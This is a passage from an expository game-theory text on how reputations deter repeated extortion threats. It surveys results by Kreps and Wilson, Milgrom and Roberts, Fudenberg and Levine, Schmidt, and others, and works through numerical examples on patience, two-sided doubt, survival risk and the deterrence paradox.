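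The main result also holds in two other variants. In the first, both sides move at the same time, and an ordinary target loses something by taking the tough action even if nobody challenges it. A small doubt about the target's type still makes the ordinary target choose that action in all but the last rounds. In the second, a single threatener returns in every round. The result stays the same if only the target's type is in doubt, but it changes if the target is also unsure about the threatener.

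### A target that might be bound to refuse

Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusion from a different kind of doubt. In their model, every target that weighs its options loses by refusing a single threat, but threateners believe there is a small probability, ε, that the target automatically refuses every threat, and some chance that it automatically concedes to every threat.

The other new feature is that ordinary targets differ in how much they lose by refusing, threateners differ in what else they could do with their time, and each player knows only its own situation. Players therefore no longer toss coins to decide. In each round, an ordinary target refuses if its loss from refusing would be below a cutoff. The cutoff is higher when more rounds remain, and in the last round no ordinary target refuses. A threatener that sees a refusal concludes that the target either is bound to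 refuse or has a loss below the cutoff. An ordinary target's choice depends on its loss, but it looks random to the threatener, who doesn't know that loss.

Milgrom and Roberts show that an ordinary target refuses more readily if the series is longer, the target is more patient, it loses less by refusing, threateners have better alternatives, or ε is larger. Each effect also reinforces itself. When refusal becomes more likely, fewer threateners come, which makes a reputation more valuable and gives the target a stronger reason to refuse.

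The chance that the target always concedes affects the game only by encouraging an early test. A threatener with little to lose may make a threat near the start, before anyone has seen the target respond. One refusal shows that the target does not always concede, and the game then continues as if nobody had ever considered that possibility.

Milgrom and Roberts also calculate the most threats a target could receive if it refused every one. Suppose threateners make a threat only when they think a concession is at least 75% likely. The target then receives at most four threats if ε is one in a thousand, nine if it is one in a million and 14 if it is one in a billion, however long the series lasts.

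When the series is short and threateners have only a tiny doubt about the target, ordinary targets almost never refuse, but a refusal can still deter the next threatener. In Kreps and Wilson's version of the game, a refusal with two rounds left keeps the last threatener away with probability 1/a, however small p was beforehand. In the running example this probability is one half, just enough to offset the target's loss from refusing.

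### When every threatener knows that the target is ordinary

Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that the protection can last even after threateners have found out the truth, as long as the truth is not common knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two threateners and three equally likely situations.

| Situation | Target | What the target knows | What the first threatener knows | What the second threatener knows |
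|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bound to refuse | It is A | It is A | It is A or B |
| B | Ordinary | It is B or C | It is B | It is A or B |
| C | Ordinary | It is B or C | It is C | It is C |

In situation C, all three know that the target is ordinary. But the target can't rule out situation B, so it doesn't know whether the second threatener knows that it is ordinary.

An ordinary target gets 1 in a round without a threat, 0 if it concedes to a threat and −0.2 if it refuses. A threatener gets 1 if the target concedes, 0 if the target refuses and 0.8 if it stays away, so it threatens only if it thinks the target is more than 80% likely to concede.

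Suppose the situation is C and the first threatener makes a threat. If the target concedes, the second threatener will also make a threat, and the target gets 0 in total. If the target refuses, it loses 0.2. In C, the second threatener knows that the target is ordinary and makes a threat anyway. In B, it would be unable to tell an ordinary target from one that is bound to refuse, so it would put the chance of a concession at 50% and stay away, which is worth 1 to the target. The target considers B and C equally likely, so it expects 0.3 from refusing and refuses.

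The first threatener can work all this out, so it makes no threat, even though it knows that refusing would leave the target worse off in that round than conceding, and the target knows that it knows. This knowledge doesn't help the threatener if the target would still refuse in order to impress the next one. Selten's induction argument requires the target's payoffs to be common knowledge, which Kreps and Wilson call a very strong assumption for any real situation.

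### Beliefs that would undo the result

Other equilibria also meet Kreps and Wilson's definition. They give an example with two rounds, b = 1/2 and p = 2/3. The first threatener makes a threat, and the target concedes whatever its type. The second threatener stays away if the target conceded. If the target refused, the second threatener would take the refusal as a sign of weakness, lower p to 1/4 and make a threat.

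Given that belief, even a tough target does best by conceding in the first round, since it loses 1 and then gains a. Because neither type refuses, a refusal has probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not rule out the belief.

Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring beliefs to be "plausible". If two histories differ only in that the target refused in some rounds of one where it conceded in the other, p must be at least as high after the history with more refusals. With this condition, every sequential equilibrium leads to the same course of play, except when the initial p exactly equals one of the powers of b.

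The condition is mild. A tough target prefers to refuse and an ordinary one does not, so it would be odd for a threatener to take a refusal as evidence of weakness. The condition is also unnecessary if the tough type always refuses, because a refusal then always has positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies and a refusal cannot lower p. This is why Milgrom and Roberts can prove their equilibrium is unique without any further condition. Wolitzky likewise states that if the tough type always fights, competitors stay out until a fixed number of rounds remain in every sequential equilibrium.

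What threateners believe after a target concedes matters more. They don't have to be certain that the target is ordinary. In the worked example, if the target unexpectedly concedes with five rounds left, p only has to fall below 1/16. If p stayed above 1/16, the next threatener would still keep away, so an ordinary target would do better to concede and avoid the loss from refusing.

Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that reputation in their model is "easily shattered", and suggest that this fragility gives it its power. Outside the model, threateners may excuse a concession, for example because the demand was unusually small. An ordinary target that can count on this has less reason to refuse.

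### Where the tough type comes from

The models assume a tough type, and the result depends on that choice. Wolitzky notes that a small chance that the chain store always tolerates entry would change nothing. Kreps and Wilson had already suspected that a clever choice of the initial doubt could produce almost any result, and that game theory would not help in making that choice.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, confirmed the suspicion for two players who both stay for the whole game. By varying the kind of "crazy" type, while keeping it as unlikely as they wished, they could reproduce the whole range of equilibrium payoffs of an endlessly repeated game. In the simplest version of their method, the crazy type follows a pattern of play until someone departs from it, then switches permanently to an equilibrium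 of the single-round game. This makes it worthwhile for ordinary players to follow the pattern too, until near the end.

A similar construction works for threats. Suppose threateners think there is a small chance that the target is bound to refuse in odd-numbered rounds and concede in even-numbered ones. An ordinary target could imitate this pattern for most of a long series, and threateners would then make threats only in the even-numbered rounds. The target's average payoff would approach a/2 instead of a.

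The danger is smaller if threateners consider several theories about the target at once. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the equilibrium keeps the same general form if threateners also consider targets that refuse until some fixed number of rounds remain and then give in, as long as they still give some probability to a target that always refuses. More general results, which hold in any equilibrium and for many types of target at once, require the same condition.

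Threateners have good reasons to take that possibility seriously. Milgrom and Roberts point out that the target may be playing a larger game in which refusing pays, or may already have committed itself to refusing. It may be an organisation whose members disagree, so its decisions serve no single aim. It may also have mistaken ideas about how others will respond. A threatener would have to rule out all of these to be certain that the target will concede.

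The doubt has to be of the right size as well as the right kind. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, proved that doubt about payoffs in the single encounter can reproduce the effect of assuming players who are bound to a plan, whatever the plan, if the payoffs can vary enough. The construction is easy for a plan as simple as always refusing, because the target only needs to be better off refusing than conceding each time.

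But Weinstein and Yildiz also proved a result in the other direction, for games such as the prisoner's dilemma where discarding bad choices step by step leaves a single outcome. If it is common knowledge that the payoffs are close to the original ones, the players repeat that outcome in every round, however long the game lasts. The threat game has a similar limit. Suppose threateners are unsure only whether refusing lowers the target's payoff by 0.9 or 1.1. If everyone knows that refusing lowers it, the induction argument still applies. For doubt to change the outcome, threateners must think the target might gain by refusing or be unable to give in, or at least suspect that someone else thinks this possible.

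Trockel objected that none of this resolves Selten's paradox, because it replaces Selten's game with a different one. He accepted that the new game is often more realistic, and thought that people who study real markets shouldn't worry about the paradox. An agent deciding whether to refuse a threat should use whichever game is more realistic.

Trockel also pointed out that both models assume all the threateners agree on what the alternative type might be, how likely it is, and how to revise that probability. This assumption is harder to defend in practice, because real threateners may start with different opinions and draw different conclusions from the same refusal. A target's reputation may therefore deter some of them and not others.

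## How far patience protects the target, and how a patient threatener weakens it

Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium assumes that threateners know how many rounds remain, consider only two types of target, and hold plausible beliefs. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that a patient player needs none of these assumptions.

Their theorem is about a long-run player, who plays in every round and cares about later rounds, facing a series of short-run players, who each care about only one round. The long-run player has a fixed action to which it would most like to commit publicly. Suppose the short-run players give some positive probability, however small, to its being a type that always takes this action. Then the long-run player's payoff has a lower bound that holds in every Nash equilibrium, and as the player becomes more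 patient, this bound approaches what it would get from a public commitment.

For a target of extortion, the action to commit to is refusing. Nobody would threaten a target known to be bound to refuse, so a public commitment gives the target a payoff of *a* in every round, which is 2 in the running example.

The theorem removes most of the equilibria that made the endless series hard to predict. For instance, if the target is patient enough, a small doubt about it rules out constant concession, because one refusal would seem to prove that the target was tough and would end the threats.

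### Counting the threats

A short-run threatener makes a threat only if it expects a refusal with probability at most b. As in Kreps and Wilson's model, each refused threat therefore multiplies p by at least 1/b.

A tough target always refuses, so the probability of a refusal is never below p, and nobody makes a threat once p exceeds b. For a target to receive a kth threat after refusing all the earlier ones, its initial p must therefore have been at most bᵏ. So a target that always refuses receives at most

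ln p / ln b

threats, rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose threateners initially think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the target is tough, and b is 1/2. The formula gives 6.6, so threateners make at most six threats. After six refusals, p is at least 0.64, and a seventh threatener would expect to lose by making a threat.

At worst, all six threats come at the start. The target then gets −1 in each of the first six rounds and 2 in every later round. Economists usually express such a stream of payoffs as a discounted average, which is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − ρ. A target that got 2 in every round would have an average of 2. In the worst case here, the average is

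−(1 − ρ⁶) + 2ρ⁶ = 3ρ⁶ − 1.

This is about 1.82 if ρ is 0.99, but only about 0.59 if ρ is 0.9. An ordinary target doesn't have to refuse every threat in equilibrium, but it could, so its equilibrium payoff can't be lower than this. The next table gives the guaranteed average for other values.

| Initial chance that the target is tough | Most threats it can receive | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.999 |
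|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 1.19 | 1.91 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.59 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.16 | 1.74 | 1.97 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0 | 1.48 | 1.94 |

The guarantee is weak at a ρ of 0.9 because the target's losses come first. If ρ is the chance of another round, the target can expect ten rounds and might spend six of them refusing threats. When p is 1 in 100, the formula gives a value below 0 for any ρ less than about 0.83, which is useless because a target can secure 0 by always conceding. Such a target may still do well in some equilibria, but the counting argument no longer guarantees this.

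The guarantee also weakens if threateners have more to gain. If b is 0.9 instead of 0.5, a target with a p of 1 in 100 could receive 43 threats, and its guaranteed average at a ρ of 0.99 falls from 1.82 to 0.95.

The limit stays the same whatever other types of target threateners consider possible, as long as they give probability p to a target that always refuses. They may suspect, for example, that it refuses only in odd-numbered rounds or gives in after a hundred refusals. Unusual types can therefore no longer produce almost any outcome, as they could in Fudenberg and Maskin's constructions.

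In the endless series, the effect of refusing depended on which equilibrium the threateners were following. The causal reasoner can now predict that a policy of refusing will bring at most six threats, whichever equilibrium they follow. It still has to assume that the threateners know how often targets refuse in that equilibrium and update their beliefs correctly.

### Why an untested reputation does no harm

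Levine and Fudenberg qualify their theorem for games in which the players move in turn, because different strategies of the long-run player may then look the same to observers. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (a 1992 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 1993), Schmidt gives the example of a buyer who decides whether to buy before the seller chooses between high and low quality. If the buyer doesn't buy, nobody sees which quality the seller would have delivered. An honest seller may therefore never get the chance to prove its honesty, and it earns nothing while buyers stay away.

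The players in the threat game also move in turn, and nobody sees how the target would have responded in a round without a threat. But a threatener can avoid finding out only by leaving the target alone, which is what the target wants. The target then gets a payoff of *a* in every round, unlike an untested seller, which loses its sales. Schmidt shows that this holds for a class of games that includes the threat game, so the theorem applies to them without the qualification. Later threateners must still see the refusals that occur.

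### When the same threatener comes back

The counting argument assumes that each threatener cares about only one round. A long-run threatener that hopes to gain enough later might make a threat even if it expects the target to refuse. It might want to test the target, expect a reward for persisting, or have a reputation of its own to build.

In Kreps and Wilson's finite series, the outcome is the same whether one threatener with known payoffs keeps returning or a new one appears each time. But in some endless series, a reputation becomes almost worthless once both players are patient.

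Pei (2023), in *Lecture 5*, a set of Northwestern University lecture slides, works through an example by Cripps and Thomas. Two partners each earn 1 in a round if the first works and the second joins in, and otherwise both earn nothing. The second partner thinks there is a small chance that the first is a type that always works. Cripps and Thomas proved that if this chance is small enough and the partners are equally patient and patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the first partner's average payoff is close to 0, even though both would benefit if the first built a reputation for working.

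In this equilibrium, the first partner usually works but occasionally shirks, and the second stays out for a long time. If the second joined in a round when the first shirked, the punishment would be that both earn nothing from then on. A patient player gives so much weight to a permanent punishment that even a tiny chance of shirking keeps the second partner out. But if shirking is that rare, seeing the first partner work is only weak evidence that it always will. The first partner's reputation therefore grows so slowly that most of the value of the partnership is gone before the second joins.

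Pei points out that this equilibrium breaks down if the second partner also allows for a type that chooses at random between working and shirking, or if the partners could agree to abandon a punishment that hurts them both.

A target can't be held back in this way, because a threatener that always leaves it alone gets 0 whatever the target does, so no one can punish the threatener for staying away. Schmidt's theorem relies on this feature. Schmidt defines a game as having conflicting interests if the action the long-run player would most like to commit to holds its opponent to the lowest payoff that can be forced on it. The threat game meets this definition because the target would most like to commit to refusing, and a threatener facing certain refusal can get no more than the 0 it can always secure.

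Suppose a long-run threatener makes a threat it expects the target to refuse. It must expect to recover the loss later, since it could have had 0 by staying away. Because it discounts the future, it can't wait indefinitely for this recovery. So within a fixed number of rounds, there must be one in which the target concedes with at least some minimum probability. If the target refuses in that round as well, p rises by at least a fixed proportion. Since p can't exceed 1, this can happen only a limited number of times, so the number of threats is limited too.

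The limit is higher for a more patient threatener, which can wait longer to recover its losses. The target's protection therefore depends on its patience relative to the threatener's. Schmidt proved that for any threatener discount factor below 1, a sufficiently patient target secures nearly a on average in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types the threatener considers possible.

The target can average close to a and still start badly. Schmidt notes that the less patient player may do well in the early rounds, which matter a great deal to it but little to a very patient opponent. A less patient threatener could therefore gain substantially, by its own reckoning, from a target that considers itself almost fully protected.

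Schmidt also showed that, apart from trivial cases, the result does not extend to games without conflicting interests. In any such game, if the opponent is patient enough, some small doubt about the long-run player allows an equilibrium in which that player gets less than its commitment payoff, however patient it is. In one example, the long-run player would get 10 in every round from a public commitment. Instead, its opponent cooperates in only 19 rounds out of 20, because cooperating in the twentieth might set off a punishment, so the long-run player averages 9.5.

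### A threatener as patient as the target

Schmidt's theorem guarantees nothing to a target that is only as patient as its threatener. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, proved that a reputation can still protect a player in some games when both sides are equally patient. In these games, the opponent's best reply to the commitment leaves the opponent with only the payoff it can guarantee itself, and gives the committed player the highest payoff it can get while the opponent receives at least that much.

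Both the chain-store game and the threat game have this property. If the target is certain to refuse, the threatener's best reply is to stay away. The target then gets a, the most it can get, and the threatener gets 0. Cripps and colleagues proved that the target's average payoff approaches a in every Nash equilibrium as both sides become more patient. This holds if only the target's type is in doubt and any types other than the ordinary and tough ones are unlikely enough.

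The running example shows why the threatener's patience makes so little difference. Suppose one more refusal would convince the threatener to stay away for good. An ordinary target that refused would lose 1 now and get 2 in every later round. If it sometimes concedes at this point, conceding must be at least as good for it, so it must also expect nearly 2 in each later round after a concession. This is possible only if the threatener rarely makes another successful threat.

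A concession therefore gives the threatener 0.5 immediately and later gains worth at most another 0.25. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 0.5 and gets nothing afterwards. A threat is worth making only if the target is at least 40% likely to concede, whereas a short-run threatener needs a chance of at least 50%. The 40% minimum holds however patient the threatener is. A refusal at this stage still multiplies p by at least 5/3, and Cripps and colleagues show that a similar limit applies in earlier rounds.

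In the partnership game, by contrast, the punishment that keeps the second partner out can last forever, so its effect grows with patience. The chance of shirking in each round can then be as small as the equilibrium requires.

The condition that other types must be unlikely matters against a patient threatener, though it did not against short-run ones. Cripps and colleagues describe a type that richly rewards its opponent for holding out through an initial period. If ρ is 0.99, this period could last 69 rounds and the reward would still keep half its value. A threatener that thinks the target is probably of this type would keep making threats, hoping for the reward, and an ordinary target would suffer in the meantime. A short-run threatener would not have this incentive because it would not be around to collect the reward.

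When both players move at the same time, reputation protects a player against an equally patient opponent in only a few kinds of games. Pei reports a theorem by Chan that allows two exceptions: the games that Cripps and colleagues study, and certain games in which the committed action would be the player's best choice anyway. In all other games, if the doubt is small and the players are patient enough, the player trying to build a reputation may end up with almost any payoff above its secure minimum.

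This would be worrying if a small change to the threat game put it outside the protected class. For example, the threatener might also be a trading partner, so the target's best outcome is one in which both gain. Schmidt observes that most economic situations combine common and conflicting interests.

This is less of a problem when the players take turns. Atakan and Ekmekci (2012), in *Reputation in Long-Run Relationships*, studied two equally patient players who move in turn and see each other's moves. They proved that if one player's type is in doubt and the other's is common knowledge, the first player can secure its highest possible payoff in games like the threat game and in many games with some common interest.

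*Reputation with Long Run Players*, an earlier draft by Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), explains why the order of moves matters. Suppose that in the partnership game, the first partner sees whether the second has joined before deciding whether to work. If the second has joined, the first partner would lose both its payoff for that round and the reputation it has been building if it shirked. The second partner therefore has no reason to fear being punished for joining. In extortion, the target normally hears the demand before answering, so the moves come in the order this result requires.

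A patient threatener therefore doesn't destroy the target's protection if everyone knows that the threatener loses when the target refuses. A patient threatener is much more dangerous if the target is unsure of this.

### Doubt on both sides

A relentless threatener, one whose b is greater than 1, makes threats whatever the target's reputation. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the same threatener returns in every round, and the target assigns probability r to the threatener being relentless. The threatener still assigns probability p to the target being tough.

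An ordinary threatener now also has a reputation to protect. If it leaves the target alone once, the target learns that it is ordinary, and the threatener then stays away until close to the end of the series. As before, an ordinary target that concedes once faces a threat and concedes in every later round. Until one of them gives way, the target loses 1 in each round and an ordinary threatener loses 1 − b.

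Economists call such a contest a war of attrition. Continuing harms both sides, and whoever holds out longer wins. Here, neither side can plan to give way at a known moment. If it did, holding out past that moment would prove that it was tough or relentless, and an ordinary opponent would give up immediately. So each side gives way at random, just often enough to keep the other willing to continue.

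Kreps and Wilson work this out for a version with very short rounds and correspondingly small stakes. Suppose that b is 1/2 and there is time t left. An ordinary threatener loses 0.5 per unit of time by holding out and gains 0.5 × t if it wins, so it is willing to continue if the target gives way at a rate of 1/t. The target loses 1 per unit of time and gains 2t if it wins, so it is willing to continue if the threatener gives way at half that rate.

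Each side's reputation grows while it holds out. The target's grows faster in this example because ordinary targets give way more often, so holding out is stronger evidence. The two reputations must reach certainty at the same moment, since an ordinary player gives up as soon as it is sure that its opponent never will. If one side starts too far behind, its ordinary type must give way right away with some probability. If that side holds out, its reputation jumps to the level it needs.

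The two sides are evenly matched when

r = pᶜ, where c = b / ((1 − b)a).

The exponent c compares what each side has to gain with what it loses by fighting. The threatener's gain from a concession is b/(1 − b) times its loss from a refusal, and the target's gain from being left alone is a times its loss from refusing. In the running example these ratios are 1 and 2, so c is 1/2 and the two sides are evenly matched when r = √p. For example, a target with a 1 in 100 chance of being tough is evenly matched with a threatener that has a 1 in 10 chance of being relentless.

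The next table keeps p at 1 in 100 and gives the average payoffs of ordinary players.

| Chance that the threatener is relentless | What happens at the start | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The threatener stays away | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | The threatener gives way with probability 90% | 1.80 | 0 |
| 1 in 20 | The threatener gives way with probability 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | Neither gives way | 0 | 0 |
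| 1 in 5 | The target gives way with probability 75% | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 2 | The target gives way with probability 96% | 0 | 0.48 |

An ordinary target's expected gain comes entirely from the chance that the threatener gives way at the start. Once the fight is under way, the target expects 0 from either continuing or conceding, so a causal reasoner has no reason to prefer one to the other.

The fight can also be long. In the evenly matched case, there is a 35% chance that both sides are still holding out halfway through the series, and an ordinary player may hold out until 99% of it has passed. The target gives way first about two times in three, but it gains more than the threatener when it wins. On average, each side's losses while fighting exactly cancel its possible winnings.

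A target does better in this contest if p is higher, if it gains more from being left alone, or if the threatener gains less from a concession. The result is similar in an endless series. *A two-sided reputation result with long-run players* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2013) proves that when two equally patient players interact very frequently and each may be committed, equilibrium play approaches that of a single, uniquely determined war of attrition. The only exception is when both players want the same outcome. The paper's 2008 draft gives a formula for who gives way at the start, and in the running example the balance is again at r = √p.

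Equal patience therefore protects the target only if the doubt is one-sided. Cripps and colleagues acknowledge that their result fails when both players' types are in doubt, whereas results that rely on one player being more patient still hold. Under Schmidt's theorem, a target that is patient enough relative to its threatener still secures nearly a against an ordinary threatener, but it can lose 1 in every round against a relentless one. If r is 1 in 100, the target's guaranteed average can get arbitrarily close to 1.97.

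The same theorem can also benefit the threatener. A threatener would most like to commit to threatening in every round, which would hold the target's payoff down to 0. So if the threatener is sufficiently more patient than the target, it secures nearly b in every round against a target that is almost certainly ordinary. In Schmidt's discussion of the chain-store game, the outcome depends on which side is more patient and on the initial probabilities of the types.

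A long fight requires both sides to have a future in which their reputations matter. Kreps and Wilson also considered a series of threateners who each appear only once. Either all of them are ordinary or all are relentless. The first threatener has no reputation to build, so an ordinary one nearly always stays away. An ordinary target may still refuse the first few threats, because ordinary threateners would otherwise have a reason to pose as relentless ones.

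When several players compete for a reputation for toughness, the competition can use up the reputation's value. *All-in Fighting*, by Barbieri and Serena, models a finite series of battles in which each player may be an automaton that always fights with everything it has. Rational players imitate the automatons in early battles to intimidate their rivals in later ones. But a rational player gets a positive payoff only if it becomes the only one with that reputation.

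## Threats that come once or endanger the target's future

In the models so far, an ordinary target loses the same amount each time it refuses a threat, and it always survives to meet the next threatener. But a threatener may threaten a much larger harm than usual, or one that the target would not survive.

Let C be the amount by which refusing leaves the target worse off than conceding in the current round. At best, a refusal replaces a future in which the target concedes to a threat in every round with one in which nobody threatens it. Each later round is then better by a, which is worth ρa / (1 − ρ) today. So concern for its reputation gives a causal reasoner sufficient reason to refuse only if

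C ≤ ρa / (1 − ρ).

If C is 1, this gives the threshold from Kreps and Wilson's model, a ρ of at least 1 / (a + 1). In the running example with a ρ of 0.9, the right-hand side is 18, so reputation can justify refusing a threat only if the loss from refusing is at most 18 times the usual loss.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that one refusal stops all later threats and that every later threatener hears of it. If a refusal only halves the chance of each later threat, the limit falls to 9. If threats stop only after the target refuses two more of the usual size, the limit is about 12.9.

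Refusing makes sense only if suffering the harm once is no worse than paying the demand in every round from now on. With a ρ of 0.9, paying forever costs ten times as much as paying once. A target will therefore pay any demand smaller than a tenth of the threatened harm, even if it expects the same demand in every later round. In the mechanical blackmail case, the demand is a thousandth of the harm, so the victim would need a ρ of at least 0.999 to have a reputational reason to refuse.

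Extortionists therefore have a reason to threaten great harm and ask for little. Schelling (1956) remarks in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. A visible commitment makes even a large threat believable, though the threatener still has to allow for the chance that the target will refuse.

### An encounter with nothing after it

If no encounter will follow, the right-hand side of the condition is zero. An ordinary target then concedes whenever refusing would leave it any worse off than conceding.

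Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives an example that involves help rather than threats. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and a neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone, but once the neighbour has helped, the farmer would only lose by returning the help. Normally, the farmer would return it anyway, because otherwise the neighbours would refuse to help in future years. But this farmer is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, and is unlikely to meet any of them again. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone.

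Retirement has the same effect on a target of extortion. If everyone knows that the target is about to leave for good, refusing can't bring it any later benefit, and threateners can work this out. A target that only suspects that an encounter is its last may still have reason to refuse. If it sees a 10% chance that a long series will follow, with a ρ of 0.9 from then on, its expected gain from refusing could be as high as 1.8, which is enough to justify refusing a threat of the usual size.

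The same encounter may be the last for one party and one of many for another. Schelling compares a union that negotiates with many plants to a management that has only one. The union can point to all the other negotiations in which a concession would hurt it, but the management can't. Similarly, after a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has future accidents to consider.

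### One large threat among many small ones

Even a target with a long future may face one threat that is too large to refuse. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the target loses 1 by refusing each ordinary threat but 30 by refusing one large threat. By conceding to the large threat, the target saves 30 now and loses at most 18 later, so it concedes, and the threatener can calculate this too.

A record of refusing small threats does little to discourage a large one. Suppose threateners think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the target will refuse every threat, and that an ordinary target would certainly refuse small threats to protect its reputation. After 100 refusals of small threats, the probability is still 1 in 100, because both types would have refused every time. A threat large enough to make an ordinary target concede therefore still has a 99% chance of succeeding.

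A record of refusing small threats would be better evidence of toughness if ordinary targets often gave in to them. But to deter the large threat, the record must also be evidence that the target would refuse however great the harm. Kreps and Wilson's tough target prefers refusing to conceding by a margin of 1, so if the harm increases by 29, that target also does better to concede.

Reputations for honesty have a similar weakness. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied an agent whose motives are uncertain and who can become credible only through reliable conduct. The agent benefits from providing accurate information or useful services for a time, but in some situations it then benefits from exploiting the reputation it has built. Salonen and Wiberg (1987) summarise the idea in *Reputation Pays*, writing that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to have better opportunities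 later.

Salonen and Wiberg illustrate this kind of imitation with a board that fills a post in each of five rounds. One candidate is dependable and worth 0.5 to the board. The other is worth 1 when following the board's preferred policy and 0 otherwise. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the second candidate shares its aims, so it would choose the dependable one for a single term. Over five rounds, it chooses the second candidate from the start. If this candidate doesn't share the board's aims, they still follow its policy for three rounds to keep the post, then abandon the policy half the time in the fourth round and always in the fifth.

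The candidate's good behavior depends on the stakes staying the same. In the third round, abandoning the board's policy would gain the candidate 1 immediately and lose them 2 over the remaining rounds. If that round came with special powers that tripled the immediate gain, the candidate would do better to abandon the policy. The board could not have predicted this from the first two rounds, because both types behave identically in them. If the board knew about the special powers in advance, it would choose the dependable candidate for that round.

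Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, analyse what observers learn when some tests are harder than others. In their model, an agent decides in each round whether to keep up a costly practice, such as a firm's environmental programme, while business conditions vary at random. A strong agent always continues. A weak one continues in good conditions, stops in very bad ones, and chooses at random in between. The agent's reputation improves only when it continues in worse conditions than any it has faced before, so its reputation depends only on the hardest test it has passed. For a target of extortion, that test is the refusal that did it the most harm.

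If threateners take a concession to a large threat as proof that the target is ordinary, the target loses its protection against small threats too. Even if they excuse the concession because the threat was so large, they learn that large threats work and may make them more often.

### A threat that could end the series

A refusal may also destroy the target, or leave it unable to act. Let s be the probability that it survives. Since a reputation is useful only to a survivor, the most it can gain by refusing is

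s × ρa / (1 − ρ).

In the running example, the limit of 18 falls to 9 if the target has an even chance of surviving a refusal, and to 0 if refusing means certain destruction.

Destruction also increases C, because the target loses everything else it would have had. The running example gives a target that concedes a payoff of 0, but this is only a baseline for comparing its choices. A victim who pays every extortionist still has the rest of its life. Let w be the value of that life in each later round, after paying. If refusing costs 1 in the current round and then destroys the target with probability 1 − s, the full cost is

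C = 1 + (1 − s) × ρw / (1 − ρ).

If w is 10, ρ is 0.9 and s is 0.5, C is 46, about five times the limit of 9. The next table gives the lowest chance of survival at which refusing could be worthwhile, still assuming that one refusal would end all later threats.

| Value of each later round to a target that pays (w) | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
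| 10 | 84.3% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Patience helps very little unless the target has almost nothing else to lose, because a patient target places more value on both its future freedom from threats and its future existence. The choice depends mainly on how much extortion takes from the target in each round compared with what the target has left. A target that values its remaining life at 50 times what extortion takes should refuse only if it is about 98% sure of surviving.

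The risk of being destroyed undermines the results showing that reputation protects a sufficiently patient target. Levine and Fudenberg's theorem relies on the target outlasting a limited number of threats (six in the earlier example). If each refusal carries a 10% risk of destruction, a target that has to refuse all six has a 53% chance of surviving.

Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, proves more generally that if the players' actions can end the game for good, a reputation may be useless even to a patient player whose every action is visible. The game may end before the player has built the reputation or benefited from it.

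Conceding can also endanger the target. In Luo's version of the chain-store game, a firm that lets a competitor in may lose its market permanently. An extortionist might similarly demand resources the target needs to survive. Suppose w is 10, ρ is 0.9 and each concession carries a 10% risk of destruction. The target then has reason to refuse if its chance of surviving a refusal is at least 40%, rather than the 84% required when conceding carries no such risk.

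Luo shows that the firm in this version can still do as well as it would by publicly committing to fight, but only if it values the future enough to make fighting worthwhile and competitors who hold the same belief about it act in the same way. Without the second condition, in some equilibria the firm gets no more than the minimum it can secure for itself.

A target may also survive a refusal but come out of it weaker. In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) examines states with limited resources that face several challengers. In these models, a state may have to concede to one challenger to keep enough strength to deter the others. Refusing then uses up resources that would have protected the state, and may invite the threats it was supposed to prevent.

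### Policies of refusal and the paradox of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence combines a last encounter with enormous destruction. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described the resulting paradox in 1978. In MacIntosh's version, from *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013), you lead a superpower whose enemy is considering a nuclear attack, and the two sides will never meet again. The enemy can read your character, so you can't bluff, and your only hope of preventing the attack is to sincerely intend to retaliate. You want as little harm as possible to anyone, so you would most prefer no attack, then an attack without retaliation, and last an attack followed by retaliation.

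You have good reason to intend to retaliate if attacked, because the intention may prevent the attack. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating only adds to the harm and deters nobody. If you know that you would realize this at the time, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to retaliate. *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986) states the paradox as "It is rational for A to intend to act irrationally."

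You rank the outcomes in the same order as the chain store in the 20th town. A causal reasoner therefore doesn't retaliate after an attack, no matter how much it had wanted the enemy to expect retaliation.

The enemy's doubt about whether the leader would retaliate may still prevent the attack. If an unanswered attack would gain the enemy 1 and retaliation would cost it 999, any probability of retaliation above one in a thousand would deter it. In MacIntosh's version, the enemy has no doubt because it can read the leader's character. Once an attack has happened, the enemy's earlier doubt gives the leader no reason to retaliate.

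Gauthier responded by changing the standard of rational choice. He argued that a person who wants their life to go as well as possible should judge a way of deliberating by its overall effect on that life, including the commitments it makes possible. The farmer who is leaving for Florida would do better by sincerely promising to return the neighbour's help. Gauthier concludes that it is rational for the farmer to keep the promise when the time comes, provided that the farmer still ends up better off than if they had never made it. The farmer does end up better off, because harvesting together is better than harvesting alone, even for someone who has to return the help.

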